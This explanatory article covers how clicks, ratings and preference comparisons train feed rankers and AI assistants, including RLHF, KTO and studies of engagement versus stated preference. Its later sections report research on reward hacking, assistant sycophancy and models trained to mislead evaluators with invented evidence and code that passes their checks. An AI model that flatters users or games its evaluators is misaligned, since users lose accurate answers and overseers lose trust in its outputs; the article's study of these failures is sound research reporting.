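# Human feedback as a training and commercial input: clicks, ratings and preference data

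## How do clicks, ratings and judgements become training signals?

In machine learning, human feedback means records of how people react to a system's output, which developers use to change the system. Two large groups of products depend on it. Recommendation feeds, such as the home pages of social networks and video sites, pick what to show each person based on what that person and others have clicked, watched or shared. AI assistants such as ChatGPT learned much of how they answer from people's comparisons or ratings of earlier answers. Companies pay contractors for some judgements and collect others free from their customers. They also use both to help decide whether to release a new version of a product.

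### Kinds of feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement someone gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a survey answer or a choice between two replies. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a company treats as a judgement, though the person didn't offer it as one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised through November 2026) gives the examples of spending time on a page, closing a tab and repeating a question to a chatbot. Each of these has to be interpreted. A repeated question may mean that the first answer was poor, or that it was good enough to make the person want another.

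It also matters who gives the feedback. User feedback comes from people using a product for their own purposes, while annotator feedback comes from people whom a company pays to rate or compare outputs, usually under long written guidelines. A ChatGPT user and an annotator can both give explicit feedback by picking one of two replies, but only the user needed the answer. Developers use the term "preference data" for records of which output people chose or rated higher.

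Engagement is measured use of a product, such as clicks, viewing time, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimisation means choosing a system's outputs, or training the system, to raise those measurements. Its simplest form is ranking posts in a social feed.

### How a feed puts posts in order

Twitter published parts of its ranking code in March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (2023) and found a standard design of the kind most large platforms use. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this viewer is to like this post, to reply to it, and so on through a list of reactions. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products and sorts the posts by the total:

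score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X, as Twitter now calls itself, describes its current feed in the same terms.

Take two invented posts and only two reactions.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with weights 1 and 10 | Score with equal weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Post B | 4% | 3% | 0.34 | 0.07 |

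The less-liked post B ranks first if a reply counts ten times as much as a like, but post A ranks first if the two count equally. The viewer and the posts are the same in both columns. The probabilities come from data about behaviour, while the company sets the weights according to which behaviour it wants more of.

X published its working weights in August 2026, and they show that the ratio of ten to one is realistic. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying a post's link 20, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Unwelcome reactions had large negative weights, −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report to the moderators. Each weight multiplies the probability that one particular viewer will react, as X explained in a note it added to the code the day after it published them. Many readers mistakenly concluded that one report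 cancels 468 likes, and trade coverage such as Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, made a similar mistake by presenting the weights as points per action.

The negative weights are large because the reactions they apply to are rare. On average, a report is less than a thousandth as likely as a like. Under X's weights, post B scores 0.17. If its chance of a report is a thousandth of its chance of a like, the deduction is about 0.009, which barely changes the score. If the predicted chance of a report is instead one in a thousand, the deduction is 0.234 and the score falls below zero.

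The sum can also include predicted viewing time. Narayanan was glad that the 2023 formula left this out, because ranking by what people pause on promotes trashy material that they can't help staring at. By August 2026, X had given it a small weight of 0.004 per predicted second, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), an AI-assisted reading of the code. But by these weights, ten predicted seconds add as much as an 8% chance of a like.

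X adjusts the order produced by this sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, lowers the score of each further post by the same author, and reorders the list so that neighbouring posts differ. The weights also keep changing. Peter Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, put the weight of a like at 0.708 by December and that of "not interested" at −55.72 in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026).

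### From comparisons to a trained assistant

An AI assistant writes new replies rather than choosing from existing posts, so its developers need a way to use judgements of some replies to score any reply. The established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers start with a language model that has learned to continue text from the web. In Lambert's example, a large untuned model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders and plant-breeding treaties. Developers first train such a model on examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it to reply in the expected form.

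Developers then collect comparisons, in which the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a person marks which is better. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, although the developers reduced the marks to a win or loss before training on them. Comparisons are useful because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a better answer from a worse one is far easier than writing a good one. A win means only that the person preferred one reply to the other, and both may be wrong.

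People cannot score the millions of replies that training requires, so the developers next fit a reward model, a second language model altered to output a single number r for any reply. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links the outcome of paired contests to a score for each contestant:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula's probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on how far A's score is above B's. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. For each recorded comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. If A is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. The procedure adjusts the scores until the average loss over all comparisons is as low as possible.

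If 73 of 100 raters prefer reply A, the gap between the two replies' scores settles near 1, whether those 73 find A vastly or only slightly better. The score therefore measures how reliably a reply is preferred rather than how good it is.

Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The assistant writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Reward alone is a risky target: as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, point out, the assistant may stop producing grammatical text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

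maximise: average reward − β × KL(trained model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently two models assign probabilities to the possible replies. It is zero when the probabilities are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalises divergence between the two models.

The objective's exact solution multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B, which are equally likely at the start, and A's score is higher by 1. At β = 1 the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer A. At β = 0.1 it gives A more than 99.99% of the time, so the reply preferred by 27% of raters almost disappears from the output.

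Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, pursues the same objective straight from the recorded pairs and needs no separate reward model.

Commercial systems use several rewards at once. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written specification, and whether users like the reply. OpenAI must choose how much weight to give each signal, much as X does with likes and replies, and that choice shapes the model's behaviour. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to these signals, in an update that it withdrew within days because the model flattered people. Users' reactions can also count again before a release, when OpenAI runs A/B tests, which randomly give some users the new version, and compares ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns.

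### Learning from single ratings

A thumbs-up rates a single reply, so it doesn't provide the pair of preferred and rejected replies that the Bradley-Terry formula compares. Pairs are also scarcer and more expensive than single ratings, so developers have a practical reason to want a method that doesn't need them.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues devised, is one such method. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. For each rated reply, KTO computes how much more likely the model in training is to produce it than the starting model was. It then compares that figure with a baseline, which estimates how far the model has drifted in general. Training pushes the figure above the baseline for replies with a thumbs-up and below it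 for replies with a thumbs-down. A blunt change to the whole model that makes good replies more likely also raises the baseline, so the model improves only by learning what distinguishes good replies from others.

The comparison passes through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so a reply whose label conflicts strongly with the rest of the data has little influence. This limits the effect of stray clicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that it can also cause training to ignore examples that are correct but hard to learn. Separate weights for good and bad examples compensate when one kind outnumbers the other.

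In experiments on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO did as well as DPO or better. With one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still matched DPO after 90% of the good examples were discarded. In another test, KTO trained on only one reply per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. Its output was preferred to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO trained on full pairs. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test supports only the claim that KTO kept up with DPO on much less data. GPT-4 did most of the judging, and the ratings came from research datasets, in many cases from preference pairs split into separate examples. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product are a harder case, because users choose when to give them.

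### Proxies and reward hacking

All of these scores are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what someone cares about. A feed's operator may care whether people find their time well spent, but measure replies and copied links. RLHF uses two proxies in sequence. Developers want good answers, so they collect raters' approval of particular answers and train a reward model to predict that approval.

A proxy can be a fair guide to ordinary cases but fail when a model is optimised against it. Optimisation searches for replies with unusually high scores, which may be unusually good or may exploit an error in the reward model. Stronger optimisation finds more of these errors. Reward hacking means raising the measured score in ways that do not serve the purpose of the measure. Suppose raters tended to choose the more thorough of two answers, and the thorough answers ran longer. A reward model fitted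 to those choices may reward length itself, and an assistant can then raise its score by padding. Lambert lists this length bias among the known problems of RLHF, along with sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

To track over-optimisation, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters to label the comparisons. A smaller proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the assistant trains against the proxy. Both models then score the assistant's replies. Over-optimisation has set in once the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score stalls or falls. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but the gold model only approximates human judgement, so the method can't reveal errors the two models share. The drift penalty helps by keeping the assistant's replies close to the kind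 of text the reward model learned from, but it doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes.

People who write posts on a feed can game its scoring. Once they know that replies count for a lot, some will write posts just to get replies. According to Mick, X now labels such posts and has written a rule that excludes predicted replies from their score, though one switch is outside the public code and he could not confirm that the rule is live.

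### How much of training still rests on people

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to continue text. In early 2023, RLHF was the main focus of post-training. It is now one component among several, and nobody outside the laboratories can say how large its share is. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The alternatives differ mainly in who or what does the judging.

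| Signal | Source of the judgement | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons and ratings | Annotators or users | Tone, helpfulness and other qualities that are hard to write down |
| Written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI | A language model that picks the better of two replies in the light of a principle | Preference data in bulk |
| Rubrics | A language model that checks a reply against a list of criteria for that prompt | Scientific reasoning, factual accuracy |
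| Checkable tasks | An automatic test or answer key | Mathematics, code |

AI has replaced human work most in writing example answers, where stronger models now produce better text than most people can supply at scale. It is less clear whether AI can replace people in producing preference data. Academic studies find that AI-generated comparisons perform about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. This may be explained by Lambert's rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but considerably biased. Collecting more human labels averages out the noise, but collecting more labels from the same AI judge does not remove its bias. Some developers use both and send the difficult comparisons to people.

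The growth in computing power is in training on tasks whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that popularised this kind of training in 2025, used 147,000 processor-hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain its base model. Lambert expects post-training's share of computing power to keep rising across the field. But processor-hours are a poor guide to influence, because a comparatively small amount of preference training can set the tone of every answer a model gives. People also write the principles used for AI feedback, and the language model that applies them has usually been through preference training itself, so AI feedback is partly indirect human judgement.

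## Do clicks and viewing time show what people want?

Ranking a feed by predicted likes, replies and viewing time depends on the assumption that what people do shows what they want. Economists call this revealed preference. Asking people what they want gives their stated preference. The two often agree, but there is dispute over how often they differ and whether a company could tell from its own data when they do.

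### The host and the bowl of chips

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party where a guest quickly eats most of a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right, though the host would have seen the same nearly empty bowl.

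Their model of a social media user has two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the post on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and decides whether to open the app in the first place. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones, a value judgement that some defenders of people's right to choose for themselves would reject. Four quantities describe the content and the user:

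| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Average value of a post to system 2, while system 2 is still interested |
| W | Value of whatever else the user could have done in that time |
| q | "Span": the chance, after each post, that system 2 still wants more |
| p | "Moreishness": the chance that a post hooks system 1, so that the user moves to the next one without considering whether to leave |

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post brings a net benefit of v − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when a post fails to hook system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the phases together gives:

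expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app and both figures are zero.

Moreishness lengthens the visit and lowers the benefit. Take W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and let a company make its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness p | Posts per visit | Benefit to the user |
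|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

The company sees engagement rise with every change until, just past p = 0.91, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest visits gives the user no net benefit.

Now suppose the company improves the content instead. It keeps p at 0 and raises q from 0.8 to 0.9, so people stay interested for longer. Visits grow to 10 posts and the benefit doubles to 20. The company could also have reached 10 posts by raising p to about 0.83, but that would have cut the benefit to 5. The average visit length in its records would be the same either way.

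Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. It still goes wrong, because it can observe how long people stay but not what they gain. The model deliberately leaves out the usual explanation for feeds that people regret using, which is that advertising pays companies to hold attention. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to reorder the feed, using only the person's past behaviour, would also end up promoting whatever held them longest. If this is right, a platform that gave up advertising would still need better evidence of what its users want. Advertising makes the problem worse mainly by weakening the motive to look for that evidence.

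### When engagement is a good guide

Moreish content isn't always bad for people. Posts that hook system 1 may also be more enjoyable, so suppose that v rises with p, from 3 towards 4, while the other numbers stay as before. The benefit then grows from 10 to about 11.5 as p approaches 0.55, then falls, reaching zero near p = 0.94. Until p reaches about 0.55, a company that aimed for longer visits would be helping its users.

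Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial in only two ways. It may be more moreish, meaning that consuming some makes people want more, or it may hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

They also give conditions under which maximising engagement does little harm: no content is very moreish, and all of it has roughly equal value. If p never exceeds α, and v always lies within β of some typical value v₀, then the benefit lost by maximising engagement is at most

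2β × T + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

where T is the length of a visit with the content that would be best for the user. With α = 0.05, β = 0.1, v₀ = 3 and T = 5, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a benefit of around 10. A company with content like this could safely rely on its engagement data.

It is hard for a company to know what kind of content it has, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out. The company could survey people at the end of a visit and check whether longer visits leave them more or less satisfied. It could insert reminders to take a break. If many people leave at the reminder, system 1 was probably keeping them there. It could also track how many people come back. In the model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so longer visits by fewer people would be a bad sign.

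### The reply from retention

The industry says it cares about whether users come back. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) gives a careful version of this defence, arguing that company leaders mostly want long-run retention, which they measure by daily active users, and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. On this account, they rank by engagement because it is easy to measure and because doing so increases retention. In experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds typically remain active at rates 1% to 9% higher than people whose feeds show the newest posts first, and the difference in time spent is larger.

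When researchers working with Meta gave people roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept a group of users on a chronological feed from 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2015 that viewing time was strongly correlated with members keeping their subscriptions.

This is good evidence that engagement carries information about what brings people back. But the newest-first feed is a weak baseline. In the 2020 experiment, it also removed Facebook's quality filters, which raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70%. Beating it doesn't show that engagement ranking is close to the best a company could do, even for retention.

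Companies have improved retention by relying less on engagement. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos by clicks alone and added viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but people came back more in the long run. YouTube later demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-like. Viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed the comparison group's.

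Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing some quality measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experiments that decide whether a feature launches usually last one or two weeks, so a normal launch test would probably have given the wrong answer about both YouTube's demotions and Facebook's filters.

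Cunningham argues that engagement captures an immediate reaction. This is fine for jokes and pictures, which people can judge on the spot, but it works badly for news, because people can't tell at once whether an appealing headline is true. He writes that if people could choose apples only by their looks, shops would offer beautiful apples with little taste.

He thinks retention data support the critics' case for some kinds of content but not others. Clickbait and spam drive people away in the end, but nudity, abuse and hyper-partisan politics often don't. Demoting those three tends to reduce retention, and users often give fairly positive answers when companies ask about them. A company that limits such material is usually responding to advertisers, regulators or its own ethical views.

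Return visits are also imperfect evidence on Kleinberg and colleagues' own terms. A person who comes back shows that the visit seemed worth more than the alternative, but not by how much. The inference fails when someone opens the app out of habit or follows a friend's link, because system 2 made no decision to visit.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's history shows how easily a company can misread an active response. In 2018 it changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, on the theory that people value posts they respond to more than posts they only scroll past. Internal documents reported by newspapers in 2021 showed that an emoji reaction, including the angry face, counted five times as much as a like. Facebook later cut the angry reaction's weight in steps, reaching zero in 2020.

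Workshop participants gave the theory some support, telling Cunningham and colleagues that effortful responses, such as long comments, tend to predict retention better than easy ones. But people also comment on things that annoy them. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In 2021 the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank posts about politics and civic life. Two other platforms at the workshop had also adopted special rules for political and health content.

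### What Twitter users said about their feeds

If engagement ranking gives people what they want, they should say so when they see the results. Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025).

The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, hiding the page while it collected them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, which emotions the author expressed, and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet affected their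 view of their own side and the other side.

The results below compare the engagement ranking with the newest-first feed. They are given in standard deviations, which measure how much the tweets in the newest-first feed varied. Researchers usually regard 0.2 as a small effect.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
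| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than those in a list sorted by time, which is some evidence that engagement reflects what people want. But the difference was tiny for a system that had so much data about each user and was being compared with such a simple alternative. For political tweets, people wanted the ranked selection less than the list sorted by time.

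With the engagement ranking, readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a company that tests for return visits would end up with a pleasant feed. The results instead fit a system that favors tweets that provoke strong reactions of any kind, and for political tweets the reaction was mostly anger.

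The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking and left readers happier.

That improvement had a drawback, since giving people the feed they ask for may mean they hear less from those they disagree with. The stated-preference feed was less partisan almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side. It was less hostile because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement ranking.

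This result may be specific to politics. Agan and colleagues, whose Facebook research Milli and colleagues discuss, defined groups by race or religion and found the reverse. Ranking by engagement showed people more of their own group, and ranking by stated preference showed them less. People may favour their own political side on reflection as well as on impulse, in which case asking them what they want would not remove the bias.

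Milli and colleagues also tried using hostility to break ties, so that the calmer of two equally wanted tweets came first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. The experiment had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could achieve with its full stock of posts. The pool may not have included a civil tweet from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the audit recorded each feed at a single moment.

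### Changing live feeds

Ratings of individual tweets don't show whether a different feed would change how people feel or how much they use a site. Several field experiments have tested this on real feeds, and the effects are mostly small.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of seeing more or less of the hostility that Milli and colleagues had measured. *Science* published a revised version in 2025. Over ten days, 1,256 users of X let a browser extension reorder their feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and the extension moved those posts down for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than a control group, and people who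 saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness shifted while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

The 2024 version reports no significant effect on engagement, but this doesn't rule one out. People liked 4.15% of posts when the extension demoted hostile ones, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and 5.46% when it added hostile ones, compared with 4.48%. Repost rates differed in the same directions. A larger experiment might well find that hostility increases engagement, though probably only modestly.

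Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the whole ranking rather than one kind of post. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had deliberately chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. Those in this group who had to switch to the algorithmic feed used X more, by 0.14 standard deviations, but were no more satisfied with their lives.

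The experiment also gives reason to doubt that a newest-first feed reflects only people's own choices. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following such accounts after they switched it off. The accounts people follow in any such comparison may therefore partly reflect earlier recommendations. Switching the algorithm on also made some political opinions more conservative, and switching it off did not move them back. Neither change affected hostility between supporters of opposing parties (affective polarisation).

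In the largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or that both Democrats and Republicans would probably value. Another added items from credible news organisations.

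Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's own ranking was not the best possible one for holding attention, since outsiders increased the time people spent there using only a browser extension. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could serve society better without hurting their business. The effects are small, and the extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, so the results justify larger tests but don't prove that conclusion.

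Stray and colleagues found that changing how feeds were ranked for months had no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. These null results are a problem for the stronger claims against engagement ranking. If feeds mostly showed people posts that were hard to resist but bad for them, changing the ranking might be expected to make them feel better. People rated their experience of the sites slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that drop came from adding news and posts that challenged political stereotypes, possibly because they displaced posts that people had valued.

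Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that compared an engagement ranking and a chronological feed with a ranking that demoted very frequent posters and toxic posts. The new ranking reduced people's exposure to toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before.

In all of these academic experiments, the alternative rankings were meant to serve social goals, such as reducing hostility. None of the experiments ranked a live feed by what each user said they wanted, so they can't show how much better off people would be with such a feed.

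### Putting survey answers into the ranking

Some companies ask a small random sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the score used to rank posts. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop were already doing this.

Meta now uses surveys of its users to help rank Reels, its short videos on Facebook. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), the change raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. The trade publication Social Media Today gives the company's figures for how well recommendations matched users' true interests: 48.3% before the surveys and more than 70% after. Meta presumably judges true interest by the survey answers, in which case the increase mainly shows that it has become better at predicting those answers. The rise in retention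 is better evidence, and suggests that the earlier ranking, built on likes and viewing time, missed something that mattered to users and to the company.

Surveys also have limits. Few people answer them, and one platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real ones. In Cunningham's experience, most survey answers follow engagement closely, and people often describe misinformation as "informative" or worth their time. A survey can therefore identify videos that people regret watching, but not false ones that they believed.

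## What do human raters reward?

Paid raters can read more carefully than people scrolling through a feed, but they can also believe a false answer. RLHF treats a rater's choice as a measurement of which reply is better. This works if raters have a preference, the task captures it, and pooling many raters cancels out their errors. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that these conditions often hold when one reply is plainly better, but expect them to fail on questions of value, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

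### How firm is a rater's choice?

For *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot replies and explain their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the reply the person had rejected as their choice. People noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected reply, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

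This doesn't prove that the original choices were careless, because people can choose sensibly and then forget what they chose. Low agreement between raters is more worrying. Wu's participants agreed with the existing labels in hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, only 56.1% of the time, when random choice would give 50%. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators 63% of the time.

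A developer may not notice how much error the labels contain. Wu reversed some labels and retrained reward models. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but reversing between a sixth and a third of them, depending on the model, halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected replies. Errors did the most damage in close comparisons, where raters are probably least reliable.

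### Agreement with the user

Raters can also share a bias, and collecting more labels won't remove it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided the main evidence that raters tend to prefer replies that agree with the user.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The assistants praised a poem or argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often apologised when a user doubted a correct answer, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also repeated users' errors. For example, when a user attributed a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath, they discussed it as Plath's, though they could name the true author when asked.

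To test whether human judgements encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model using those features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of pairs it had not seen, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would win, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. The effects were modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

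The researchers then tested how crowd workers and the reward model for Claude 2 handled 266 popular misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the persuasive reply, but it lost 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and did not hold the misconceptions themselves.

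The researchers generated up to 32 replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, a method called best-of-N. The effects were mixed, but some kinds of sycophancy decreased, including repeating the user's mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, both biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased. A version of the reward model whose input began with a request for truthful answers consistently selected less sycophantic replies than the standard version.

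### How a slight leaning grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains formally when training turns such a preference into behaviour. Suppose a user states something false, and the assistant initially agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. Suppose also that raters prefer the agreeing reply by 55 to 45. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing reply then scores higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. After training, the assistant agrees 23% of the time at β = 1 and 65% of the time at β = 0.1.

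The starting rate also matters, because preference training of this kind amplifies behavior the model already shows. An assistant that agreed only once in a thousand prompts would still agree less than 1% of the time at β = 0.1.

Light training shifts a model toward agreeing or correcting, depending on which kind of reply has the higher average score. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 over nine corrections out of ten, but prefer the tenth correction by 95 to 5. That one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones, so the average score favours correction even though agreement wins most of the comparisons. Excellent corrections in the comparison data can therefore do a lot to shift the model toward correcting.

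Shapira and colleagues also took many prompts containing a user's mistake and used public reward models to score 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. These results support Sharma and colleagues' finding, though the reward models scored correction higher on most prompts.

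### Wrong answers that look right

Raters can also approve a wrong answer because it is hard to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes this more common. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The 35 evaluators in the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the 10 in the programming task were students with programming experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

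| Task | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The evaluators spent as much time as before or slightly more. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed every test the evaluators tried but failed others.

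Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the reading questions became unanswerable, and it never gave the reward model the passage. The model could therefore learn to sound right but had little way to learn which answers were correct. When they reran the version with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

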